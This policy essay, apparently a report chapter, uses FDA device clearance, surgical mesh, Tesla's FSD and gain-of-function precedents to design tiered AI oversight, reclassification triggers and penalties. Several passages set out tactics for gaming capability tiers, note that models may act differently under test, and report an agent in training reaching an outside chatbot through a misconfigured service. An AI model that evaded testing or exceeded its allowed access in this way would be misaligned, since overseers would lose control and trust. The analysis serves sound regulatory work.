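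A device's function can drift too. Innolitics, a consultancy, examined 1,457 FDA records of AI devices and found 85 clearances that relied on a predicate for a different part of the body and 35 that relied on one for a different imaging method. The predicate for a phone app that reads urine test strips was a desktop analyser. Reviewers may have had good reasons to accept each of these steps, but several in a row can result in a device very different from the original.

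Surgical mesh shows how little evidence can support a long chain of device clearances. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examines 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants each. Two were on sale before 1976, so the FDA's website has no safety data for them. The paper found no public summary for another six, although the law requires one. The summaries for the last three mentioned laboratory tests but gave no details of them and no clinical data.

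The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, whether the 510(k) route protected patients and promoted innovation. The resulting report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), concluded that the route could not become a check on safety and effectiveness as long as the standard was equivalence to an earlier device. Nobody had systematically assessed the individual devices on the market in 1976, so even proven equivalence to one of them did not show that a new device was safe or effective. The institute recommended replacing the route for Class II devices with a system that would check safety and effectiveness before and after sale.

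The committee also cited figures from 2005 to 2007, when about 15 percent of the Class II and III submissions that reached a decision involved new technological features. The FDA found 99.5 percent of those equivalent. This rate may make the FDA look more lenient than it was, because it leaves out applications that makers withdrew before a decision, and makers with weak cases may never have applied.

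The Institute of Medicine argued that data collected after sale were too poor to show whether cleared devices were safe. It did not claim that the devices were dangerous. It saw no public health crisis, and it acknowledged that long clinical use gave some confidence in the older devices.

*FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023) traced the predicates of devices that the FDA cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third of the devices had a first-generation predicate without AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed along the chain of predicates. The study found only a few recalls that might have involved the AI component, which could mean that the devices were safe, that they were too new for problems to appear, or that nobody had noticed the problems.

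The pattern continued in 2024, when 50 of the 141 different main predicates for AI devices were not AI devices themselves, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). The median review took 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for De Novo, the route for devices without a predicate. The De Novo devices were probably harder to assess, so a maker can't expect to save the whole seven months by finding a predicate, but the gap is still a reason to look hard for one.

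*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) covers the 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. A Class I recall is the most serious kind, although Class I devices are the lowest-risk class. The researchers identified predicates for 127 of these devices, and 56 of the 127 (44 percent) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall. In a matched comparison, devices that relied on recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a serious recall later (95 percent confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

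The association is strong, but it does not show that inherited flaws caused the later recalls. Some kinds of device fail more often than others, and matching may not remove all of that difference. A recall can also result from a bad batch of a well-designed device. The makers were not necessarily gaming the system either, because the rules allow them to cite recalled devices. The FDA bars a predicate only if the agency itself took the device off the market or a court found it in violation, and makers start almost all recalls themselves.

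### The case for comparison

Shapiro, a lawyer who works on medical devices, compares the 510(k) route to common law, in which each decision becomes a precedent for the next. Makers can predict what the FDA will ask for, and reviewers can concentrate on what has changed. If a knee implant differs from its predicate only in its coating, its maker has little reason to prove again that the joint bends. Premarket approval has no such shortcut, because the FDA generally can't use one company's data to assess another company's device.

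Shapiro also denies that the comparison is superficial. Submissions can run to thousands of pages, although the FDA asks for clinical data in fewer than 10 percent of cases. When a type of device turns out to be riskier than expected, the agency can move it to Class III, as it proposed in 2014 for mesh used to repair pelvic organ prolapse. It had also cancelled about 100 clearances over the life of the programme, for reasons such as serious safety problems and fraudulent data.

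Counting recalls from each review route is a poor way to judge the routes. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 28,556 devices. It found that 97 percent of the recalled devices had come through the 510(k) route, but so had nearly all devices. Compared with 510(k) devices, those with premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard (the rate over time) of any recall and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk one. This doesn't show that the 510(k) route is the safer way to review a given product, because premarket approval is for the most dangerous devices.

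The defence is convincing for small changes to well-understood devices. It depends on being able to assess properties such as electrical safety, sterility and mechanical strength separately. That is harder with AI models, because further training to improve a model's coding may also change how it answers questions about pathogens.

An AI scheme could still create chains by accident. If a developer can skip the full tests whenever a new model scores within 5 points of the previous one on some capability index, then after six releases a model could be 30 points above the last fully tested one. Measuring the 5 points from the last fully tested model would prevent this, while still letting developers reuse old evidence for minor updates.

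### Tactics open to AI developers

There is little public proof that AI developers have deliberately gamed a tier classification. Some of the tactics have close parallels in other products, while others are still hypothetical.

**Declaring a narrow use.** The declared and advertised uses of medical AI sometimes differ. Clark, Kim and Aphinyanaphongs (2023), in *Marketing and US Food and Drug Administration Clearance of Artificial Intelligence*, compared the public clearance summaries of 119 devices with their marketing. They judged 12.6 percent of the devices discrepant, because the makers advertised AI capabilities that the clearance did not cover, and another 6.7 percent debatable. Some of these companies may have been exaggerating to impress customers rather than hiding something from the FDA. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act could likewise declare only the most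 routine part of what its software does.

A company could split a hiring system into three products: one that extracts facts from CVs, one that compares them with the job description and one that sorts the results. Each might pass as performing a narrow task, even though together they decide who gets an interview. A developer could also split a training run between several specialised models and combine them later, though both examples are hypothetical.

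A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^25 operations to avoid a threshold of 10^26. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 isn't evidence of gaming, since efficient training has the same result. A cluster of models just below the threshold, with few just above it, would be more suspicious. Outsiders can't check for such a cluster while developers keep their compute figures secret, but a regulator that collected the figures could.

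**Weak testing.** Caputo and colleagues note that capability tests show only the least a model can do. A developer can therefore get a lower score by putting less effort into testing. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5 percent of attempts and the higher tier starts at a 50 percent success rate. If testers allow one attempt, the model's success rate is 5 percent and it stays in the lower tier. If they allow 20 independent attempts and count any success, the rate is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent, which puts it in the higher tier. Anthropic admitted to weak testing when it reviewed its first year under its own policy, but this appears to have been a mistake rather than a tactic. A model may also behave differently during a test than in ordinary use, which makes any tier based on tests less reliable.

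**Calling an agent an assistant.** This tactic has a close parallel in a long dispute over cars.

### Tesla's software and California's rules

The engineering organisation SAE grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the car can steer and brake, but a person must supervise it. At Level 3, the car can drive itself under defined conditions. California's rules for autonomous vehicles start at Level 3, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026).

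In December 2020, Tesla's lawyer wrote to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about the test version of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Tesla told the department that FSD was a Level 2 system. Electrek reports that the letter appeared to contradict Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, who had been saying publicly that the software would reach Level 5 by the end of the year. The DMV had not applied its autonomous vehicle rules to Tesla because the software needed a human driver, but it later re-examined that decision, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving regulation process to be further examined by California DMV*.

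Smith (2021), in *California's AV Testing Rules Apply to Tesla's "FSD"*, argues that Tesla should have followed the testing rules. Smith separates what a developer thinks its system can do now from what it hopes the system will eventually do. FSD was driver assistance judged by what it could do then, but judged by Tesla's hopes for it, it was an automated driving system under development, which selected customers were testing on public roads. California's law expects a driver, ready to take over, behind the wheel of an autonomous vehicle during such tests. If the driver's presence exempted the vehicle from the law, the rules for testing with a driver would never apply. Smith had made the same argument against Uber in 2016.

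Tesla relies on the statute's wording, which excludes driver assistance systems that are not "capable" of driving without a person's active control or monitoring. Smith replies that a system can be capable of driving but not of driving safely, which is why it needs a driver during tests.

The dispute later spread to passenger services. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in California in July 2025, with a driver in each car. In comments to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger carriers, Tesla reported more than 40,000 rides, almost all using FSD for at least part of the trip. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, proposed that carriers using Level 2 systems file the same quarterly reports as autonomous services with a driver on board. The reports include trip times, locations and mileage, while incident data has separate requirements.

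Tesla (2025) objected that this would confuse two different technologies, produce a lot of low-value data and discourage carriers from using software that prevents crashes. It also pointed out that federal regulators already collect reports of serious crashes. Those are reasonable points, but Tesla claims in the same filing that drivers are seven times less likely to have an accident with FSD engaged, and as Electrek observes, more data could help prove such a claim.

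In March 2026, the state confirmed that Tesla's service operates under the same kind of permit as a limousine company and has no autonomous vehicle reporting duties. That September, CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026) set out changes to the autonomous vehicle programme on matters such as permits, airports and vehicles without driver controls, but it did not cover Level 2 services.

In December 2025, the California DMV found that Tesla's advertising had misled customers by using the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Tesla avoided a 30-day suspension of its licences by adding "Supervised" to the name of FSD and dropping "Autopilot" from its California marketing. California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) states that the cars still could not operate as autonomous vehicles.

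That finding supports the lower classification, so this is not a proven case of gaming. But Tesla did gain from describing the system one way to customers and another way to the regulator. The DMV made the company change its advertising but did not change the classification.

An AI oversight scheme could use both of Smith's standards. An office agent that always asks for approval before sending an email would get its ordinary tier based on what it does now. If its developer was using those approvals to prepare a version that works alone, the testing rules for the more autonomous version would also apply. Requiring incident reports for supervised agents too would give developers less reason to call a product an "assistant".

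### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by gaming its way into a lower tier, and the regulator has a 10 percent chance of detecting it. A penalty of $50 million has an expected cost of only $5 million, so gaming still pays. To deter gaming, the penalty must exceed the saving divided by the chance of detection, which here is $100 million. If the chance of detection rises to 40 percent, the penalty need only exceed $25 million.

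The regulator can also make a developer it catches pay the $10 million it saved, for example by making it complete the tests it avoided. The additional penalty must then exceed G/p − G.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the developer keeps the saving | Penalty needed if it also repays the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $200 million | $190 million |
| 10% | $100 million | $90 million |
| 40% | $25 million | $15 million |
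| 80% | $12.5 million | $2.5 million |

A developer may gain much more from a lower tier than the cost of the safeguards it avoids. If the lower tier gets a model to market three months earlier, and the model earns $20 million a month, the extra $60 million brings the total gain to $70 million. With a 10 percent chance of detection, the penalty then has to exceed $700 million to deter gaming. Caputo and colleagues expect the pressure to cut corners to be strongest for the most advanced systems, which also pose the most risk.

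Very large penalties have limits. A startup with $30 million can't pay more than that, so if gaming its classification would save it $10 million, only a detection rate above one third will deter it. Under the FRONTIER Act's maximum of $1 million per violation per day, the penalty for a single violation would take 100 days to reach $100 million. Heavy penalties can also frighten honest developers into choosing a higher tier than they need. The regulator should therefore reserve them for developers that conceal or distort evidence. A developer that disclosed everything but lost the argument over its tier should only have to meet the higher tier's requirements.

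### Remedies and their gaps

Better detection lowers the penalty needed to deter gaming, so most of the effort should go into detection. The six remedies below counter different gaming tactics.

| Remedy | Most useful against | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audits | False descriptions and poor tests | Auditors' time and disruption for honest developers | Systems that the regulator doesn't know about |
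| Testers the developer does not choose | Weak elicitation | Secure access to the model, and possible delays | Abilities that no tester can bring out |
| Rating related products together | Splitting | Extra duties for some harmless products | Parts from different companies |
| Several measures at once | Staying just under one figure | More tests and more false alarms | Errors that affect every measure |
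| Public reasons | Inconsistent descriptions | Protecting trade secrets and hazardous details | Facts that the developer left out |
| Protection for staff | Deliberate concealment | Investigating mistaken or malicious reports | Small teams in which nobody speaks up |

The value of audits depends on how many the regulator conducts and how often they expose gaming. Suppose the lower tier has 200 systems, and an audit costs $500,000 and exposes gaming 80 percent of the time. Auditing 25 systems at random costs $12.5 million and gives a 10 percent chance of catching any given offender. Raising that chance to 40 percent requires 100 audits, which cost $50 million.

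Targeting audits is cheaper. If all the offenders are among the 50 systems closest to the boundary, auditing 25 of them gives the same 40 percent chance of catching an offender for $12.5 million. But developers would soon learn which systems the regulator ignores. If the regulator audited 20 systems near the boundary and five elsewhere, it would still have a 32 percent chance of catching an offender near the boundary, and no developer could be sure of escaping an audit.

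Testers need to get both their assignments and their pay from someone other than the developer they are testing. A regulator could charge all developers a fee, assign testers from an approved list and stop developers from rejecting them without a good reason. The testers would repeat some of the developer's tests using their own methods. A large gap between the two scores would suggest weak elicitation, though it could also mean that the new testers were more skilled. Caputo and colleagues warn that outside auditors would reduce corner-cutting but not end it, and that companies could gain influence over the auditors. Specialists who hope to work for a leading developer may also be reluctant to embarrass it.

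The regulator could rate split products as one system if the same company supplies them and one can act on another's output without a person in between. The three parts of the hiring system would then share a tier. The rule should cover only the functions that work together. Otherwise, a calendar that receives interview dates would need the same audit as the software that selects the candidates.

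Using several measures makes gaming harder because a developer has to distort all of them, but it also wrongly flags more safe systems. If three independent measures each wrongly flag 5 percent of safe systems, together they flag about 14 percent. A flag should therefore prompt a closer review before the system is moved to a higher tier.

Publishing the reasons for classification decisions takes little effort and lets outsiders do some of the checking. Clark and colleagues could compare FDA clearances with advertisements only because the agency publishes summaries. The missing mesh summaries show that the regulator has to enforce publication. Published decisions also show later applicants which wording succeeded, so each decision should state the facts it was based on, such as which actions the agent can take without approval. The developer should have to confirm that it describes the product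 to customers and investors in the same way as it does to the regulator.

Some gaming leaves no trace in the documents a regulator receives. If a team stops testing as soon as a score gets close to the boundary, the report will look complete, and only the people involved will know why the tests ended. Whistleblower protection should cover contractors and outside testers as well as employees, and it should apply before any harm occurs. Staff who own shares in the company may still lose a lot of money by reporting gaming. A reward could offset that loss. Ten percent of a $100 million penalty would be $10 million, as much as the developer hoped to save. Rewards that large would also attract weak claims, so the regulator would need people to sort through them.

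## Reclassifying a system that gains capabilities

Even if a developer describes its system honestly and tests it well, the system can be in the wrong tier a few months later because it has changed since the tests. Moving a system, or a whole type of system, to another tier is called reclassification. New evidence sometimes justifies a lower tier, but failing to raise a system's tier when needed is more dangerous than failing to lower it.

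Six things can raise a system's tier. Someone can train it further, connect it to new tools, let it act with fewer approvals, or give it more computing power for each task. It can reach new users, such as patients instead of doctors. Someone can also discover a capability it already had.

Extra computing power is easy to overlook as a source of new capabilities because the model itself doesn't change. OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, and 日本時事新聞 reports that the company cites such large setups as a reason for stricter controls during research. Evaluators would learn little about what 10,000 agents can do together by testing one.

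| What changes | Existing rules that cover it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | FDA rules on device changes, and the EU's one-third guideline for companies that modify someone else's model | Cheap training with a large effect |
| New tools | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models | Tools that customers add themselves |
| Wider permissions | OpenAI's review before staff use, and the EU's rule on substantial modification of high-risk systems | Permissions that widen by accident |
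| More computation per task | The EU's code of practice | Users who pay for more attempts |
| New users | FDA rules on changes in intended use, and the EU's count of business users | A few dangerous users among many harmless ones |
| Discoveries about existing abilities | The FDA's power to reclassify, and alerts from the EU's scientific panel to the Commission | Abilities that nobody looks for |

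The EU code is voluntary but has the broadest scope. Under it, developers should update their risk assessment if further training, new tools or more computation per task materially changes what a model can do. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has a similar rule for itself, with updates when capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists monitoring after release and investigations of serious incidents among the sources for its risk assessments. The difficulty is that the developer decides what "materially" means. The FDA has spent longer than any AI regulator trying to make that decision predictable.

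### When a device update needs a new submission

The maker of a cleared device needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change in intended use. FDA guidance from 2017 breaks this down for software. Suppose the clinic's AI, in the version that recommends which asthma messages a nurse should answer first, is a cleared device. Its maker would work through these questions for each update:

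1. Does the update only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, the maker records its reasoning and needs no submission.
2. Does it only return the software to the specification that the FDA last cleared? Fixing a bug that scrambled the order of messages would need no submission either.
3. Does it introduce or change a risk of significant harm that the cleared version doesn't control, or call for a new safeguard against such harm? If so, the maker needs a new 510(k).
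4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, the maker again needs a new 510(k), even if the effect is an improvement.

Letting the AI prescribe medicines would change its intended use, so it would need a new submission however well the software performed.

The maker has to compare each update with the version that the FDA last cleared, not with the previous update. Small updates therefore count together, which prevents the slow drift that a chain of predicates allows. But the maker answers the questions itself, and the FDA may learn of a wrong answer only from an inspection, a complaint or the next submission.

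### Approving a range of changes in advance

An AI device whose maker retrains it every few months could need a new FDA submission each time. In December 2022, Congress authorized the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lets a maker make the changes it describes without a new submission. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) describes these plans as a novel mechanism for devices that evolve after deployment.

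The maker submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. The plan lists the intended changes and describes how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update. It also includes an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact.

For the clinic's AI, a plan might allow retraining every three months on messages from new clinics. Each new version would have to catch at least 95 percent of urgent messages in a fixed test set, with no age group below 90 percent. The maker could not release a version under the plan if it caught 96 percent overall but only 85 percent for patients over 75. The plan would not cover prescribing, because changes generally have to stay within the device's intended use.

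Congress also guarded against drift by letting other makers use as a predicate only the version that the FDA reviewed, not a later version changed under the plan.

The approach depends on knowing in advance what a change might affect, which is realistic for software with one job. Rost notes that most of the more than 1,250 AI devices authorised by early 2025 were narrow systems and none used generative AI. Further training can have side effects in a general-purpose model, so a plan for one would have to limit the results of changes as well as the changes themselves. It could allow any update that keeps the model's scores on a standard set of dangerous tasks below an agreed level, and require a full review of any other. It would still miss a dangerous ability that those tasks did not test.

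### Surgical mesh: fourteen years to reach Class III

Change control works on one product at a time, but sometimes the regulator has put a whole type of product in the wrong class. Correcting that can take a long time, as it did with surgical mesh for pelvic organ prolapse, a condition in which organs such as the bladder drop and press into the vagina. Surgeons had long used mesh to repair hernias, and in 2002 the FDA cleared the first mesh for prolapse as a Class II device through the 510(k) route.

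In October 2008, the FDA warned doctors about complications from mesh used to treat prolapse and urinary incontinence. It had received more than 1,000 reports in three years, but it called serious complications rare. From 2008 to 2010 it received another 1,503 reports about prolapse repair alone, and in July 2011 it stopped calling serious complications rare. That September, its outside advisers favoured moving the mesh to Class III. The agency proposed this change for mesh that surgeons insert through the vagina in May 2014 and made it final in January 2016.

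After reclassification, makers had 30 months to apply for premarket approval and could keep selling their products in the meantime. In April 2019, the FDA ordered the last two makers to stop selling because they had not shown that their products were safe and effective enough. This was 17 years after the first clearance and more than ten years after the first warning.

Gaps in the evidence caused part of the delay. Doctors and patients report only some complications, and the reports omit the number of operations that went well, so the FDA could not calculate a complication rate from them. Some harms also take years to appear, and in 2019 the agency's advisers wanted to see results three years after surgery. But the 52 months between the advisers' recommendation and the final order are harder to excuse, because the agency already had its experts' opinion.

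The FDA got faster results in January 2012 by ordering makers to study the mesh's safety, which it could do before it finished reclassifying the mesh. Many makers stopped selling it instead of doing the studies. An AI regulator needs the same power, along with the power to restrict a system while deciding how to classify it.

### H5N1 and experiments that create the danger

The FDA learned about mesh from injuries. With some research, waiting for injuries would be unacceptable, because the first accident could start a pandemic.

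H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, two teams reported making H5N1 viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and transmit flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team introduced a few mutations and passed the virus from one ferret to the next until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team combined a mutated H5 gene with genes from the 2009 pandemic flu virus. No ferret that caught either virus through the air died, so the new viruses were more transmissible but not necessarily as deadly as the original.

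The teams already worked under high containment. But a rating based on the starting virus did not describe what the experiments were designed to produce, and the main public argument began only after the work was done. In December 2011, a US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. Flu researchers paused such work in January 2012, for what became a year. The board changed its mind in March, and both papers appeared in full by June. Since then, US policy has changed repeatedly:

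| Date | Change in US policy |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal funders must review projects that involve any of 15 agents and could have any of seven dangerous effects, such as making an agent easier to transmit |
| October 2014 | The government pauses new funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals |
| December 2017 | The health department ends the pause and starts reviewing such projects before funding them |
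| May 2024 | The White House publishes a single policy for all federal funders, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy is ready, and gives officials 120 days to replace the 2024 policy |

The White House missed that deadline, which fell in early September 2025.

The most useful change, made in 2017, required reviewers to consider, before a project was funded, what it could reasonably be expected to create. An AI oversight scheme could review training plans in the same way. If a developer plans to train a model on thousands of hacking exercises, the purpose of the training should trigger a review before it starts, because once the results are available, the more dangerous model already exists.

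Predictions can be wrong, so a project also needs a rule for unexpected results. In 2016, NIH told EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that funded coronavirus experiments in China, to stop and report if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent. In 2021, NIH said the group had failed to report such growth promptly, but the group disputed this. A numerical limit is a good trigger, but it works only if someone besides the researcher sees the measurements in time.

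### European rules on modified systems and models

The EU AI Act has different rules for changes to high-risk systems and changes to general-purpose models. The provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's purpose. If another company makes the change, that company takes on the provider's duties.

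If a high-risk system keeps learning after sale, changes that its provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications. The provider's description therefore serves the same purpose as an FDA change control plan. However, the FDA has to approve change control plans, while many providers under the Act don't need anyone else to approve their descriptions.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) adds that the rule applies only to these downstream companies. The guidelines treat the original developer's model as the same model however much the developer trains it later.

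Suppose a developer trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations. Another company can use up to 2 × 10^25 more to modify it without becoming a provider. That is twice the amount at which the Act presumes that a newly trained model poses systemic risk, and the company could use all of it to teach the model to break into computers.

The guideline spares the thousands of businesses that adapt a model for customer service or translation from duties meant for large developers. But compute predicts the effect of a modification less well than it predicts the strength of a new model. For example, researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2. A better rule would keep the one-third figure for paperwork and add a separate trigger for any modification that removes safeguards or trains a model for a dangerous task.

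The original developer's duties last as long as the model does, so treating its updates as the same model leaves less of a gap than it might seem. The developer must still evaluate the updated version, though no compute threshold determines when.

### Anthropic's changing test intervals

Developers' own policies usually specify when to test. METR lists timing among the policies' common elements, with tests during training, before deployment and after deployment. Choosing the interval between tests is harder, because it must be short enough to catch new abilities and long enough to run good tests.

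Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, and at least every three months. It also set a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute below the threshold for the next tier. A model just outside the buffer at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be below the threshold by a factor of 1.5.

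Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late and responded by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. It explains that the shorter interval had led its teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. The new interval was measured as six months of accumulated improvements from post-training, the training that follows a model's first and largest stage. The same revision dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation could not support a precise figure. Anthropic had also found that its tests in one area were not designed to establish the buffer.

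Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests and replaced the buffer with informal estimates. Both changes had good reasons. A three-day delay mattered little, and rushed tests can miss more than late ones. But a longer interval calls for a larger buffer.

Since February 2026, the policy has relied on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It also calls for a separate analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model. If Anthropic determines that a model used only by its staff could pose much greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

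This rule covers a stage that release-based rules miss. However, the 30 days start when Anthropic reaches its conclusion, not when staff start using the model. If the company took two months to reach that conclusion, staff could use the model for three months before the public saw an analysis. The rule also requires only that Anthropic publish the analysis, so nobody has to stop using the model while the company writes it.

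### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI ties its reviews to where a model is used rather than to fixed dates. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞 reports that the model and its safeguards must both pass a safety review before each move between stages.

An OpenAI model works in isolation during research. Once staff use it for their jobs, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk, although the model may be identical. Before staff begin using the model this way, OpenAI tests whether it evades restrictions and how easily its behaviour can be monitored, partly by replaying records of earlier work with the company's coding tool. Before public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests, attacks on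 the safeguards and, for the most capable models, outside testers. Reviewers also examine the monitoring alerts from staff use.

That last step matters because tests in isolation miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that appeared only when staff began using a model built for long tasks. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and began monitoring whole sequences of actions.

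A model can also gain access without passing any review. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training used a misconfigured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. A review between stages can't catch that kind of change, so the isolation needs constant checks.

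A system can be reclassified soon after its developer first suspects it has gained a capability. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and OpenAI confirmed this on September 1. It had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, which limited how far its models could advance in the meantime. OpenAI was slower to change its definitions. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for systems that can hack by themselves.

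### How far below the boundary the alarm must be

Because review and new safeguards take time, a scheme needs an alarm score, below the boundary, at which preparations begin. Suppose a system gains 3 points a month on a test of dangerous ability, tests are three months apart, a review takes one month and new safeguards take two. Suppose also that the scores are exact, though real scores are not.

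The worst case is a system that is just below the alarm on the day of a test. Nobody will look again for three months, and it gains 9 points in that time. It gains 3 more during the review and 6 more while the developer installs the safeguards. The alarm therefore has to be 18 points below the boundary:

3 × (3 + 1 + 2) = 18

If the boundary is 70, the alarm should be set at 52. A system that scores just under 52 in January and gains three points a month will be close to 61 at the April test, 64 when the review ends in May and 70 when the safeguards are ready in July.

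| Change to the example | Distance from alarm to boundary |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Tests every month | 12 points |
| Tests every six months | 27 points |
| Safeguards ready in advance | 12 points |
| No further gains after the alarm | 9 points |
| Gains of 6 points a month | 36 points |
| A new tool that adds 10 points at once | 28 points |

Building safeguards in advance helps as much as testing three times as often, and it doesn't push testers to rush. Freezing the system once testing raises an alarm helps even more. The developer adds no further training, tools or permissions until the safeguards are in place, and so loses about three months of improvements.

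An early alarm can also lead a developer to build safeguards too soon. Systems pass the alarm at random times between tests, so the next test comes six weeks later on average, and the safeguards are ready an average of six weeks before the system needs them. If progress stalls at 60, the developer will have paid for safeguards it never needed.

The rate of gain is the weakest assumption. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. If a regulator had set an 18-point gap between the alarm and the boundary based on last year's gain of 3 points a month, a system now gaining 6 would use up the gap in three months. It could reach the boundary on the day a test first showed it had passed the alarm. A regulator should therefore use the fastest gain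 it considers plausible over the next six months, and recalculate the gap after every round of tests.

### Amodei's waiting period

AI progress may speed up because each new model helps build the next. Amodei wants legal speed limits to stop AI from improving itself without restraint. He recommends waiting 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, which it may lengthen.

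In the timing example, the review and the new safeguards take about 90 days. A wait at the top of Amodei's range would let both finish before the model could speed up its successor's development, while 14 days would cover less than half of the review. Amodei argues that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer of a 14-day wait almost laughably small. He supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, whereas six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months. Häggström is right that 14 days would do little to slow such a process. But a company that waited 90 days would fall behind rivals that didn't, which is a reason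 to require the longer wait by law.

Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The delay probably did more for safety than the 14-day wait will, because the company used the time to improve its safeguards.

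### A list of triggers

A workable scheme would combine regular tests with event-based triggers. The developer would compare each change with the last version that had a full review, as device makers do, so that the comparison includes the combined effect of small changes.

| Trigger | What starts a new review | Until the review ends |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | A score above the alarm, or training meant to improve a dangerous ability or remove safeguards | The previous version stays in use, and planned training waits |
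| New tools | Any tool that runs code, moves money or controls equipment, unless the last review covered it | The tool stays off |
| Wider permissions | Removing an approval step, or doubling the time between effective checks | The old permissions stay |
| More computation per task | A budget more than ten times the one the testers used | The developer caps the budget |
| New users | Lay users in place of professionals, or publication of the weights | Access stays as it was |
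| A discovery | A serious incident, a near miss, or a credible outside test that contradicts the rating | The developer tells the regulator within days and restricts the ability in question |
| Time | Three months since the last full test | Normal use continues unless the test is overdue |

The figures are starting points, and a regulator should adjust them as it learns which triggers detect real changes. Some developers update their models every week, so a full review of every update would be impossible. An automatic test could screen each update, and the regulator could approve routine ones in advance through a change control plan.

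The rows on tools and computation are the weakest, because customers control both. A developer can see and limit unusual use while it hosts the model, but not once the weights are public. The review before publication should therefore assume that users will add every tool and all the computing power they can afford.

### Systems already in use

When a new version triggers a review, the simplest response is to keep the old one running. The clinic could return to the version that only recommends which messages to answer first. Mesh is harder to reverse, because removing it from a patient takes more surgery and may not be completely possible. When the FDA ended sales of the mesh in 2019, it advised women who already had it and had no complications to continue with routine check-ups. Published model weights are also hard to withdraw, because other people may already have copies.

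A discovery about the version already in use is harder to handle because there may be no safe version to go back to. Leaving the system alone until its developer meets the higher tier's requirements would repeat the mistake made with mesh. At 3 points a month, a system would gain 90 points during the 30 months that mesh makers had to apply for approval. Switching it off at once can also do harm, as customers found when Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days. A hospital that relies on an AI to sort urgent messages, for example, needs time to bring in more nurses.

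The regulator should therefore require the developer to act in steps. On the first day, the developer would block the dangerous function, stop accepting new users for it and freeze further upgrades. Within about a week, it would add the higher tier's monitoring, which is usually quicker to install than stronger security. It would then have a fixed period, such as the two months in the timing example, to install the remaining safeguards or withdraw the system. If the developer cannot block the function and the possible harm is catastrophic, it has to withdraw the system before adding the safeguards, except for the few customers whose safety depends on the system.

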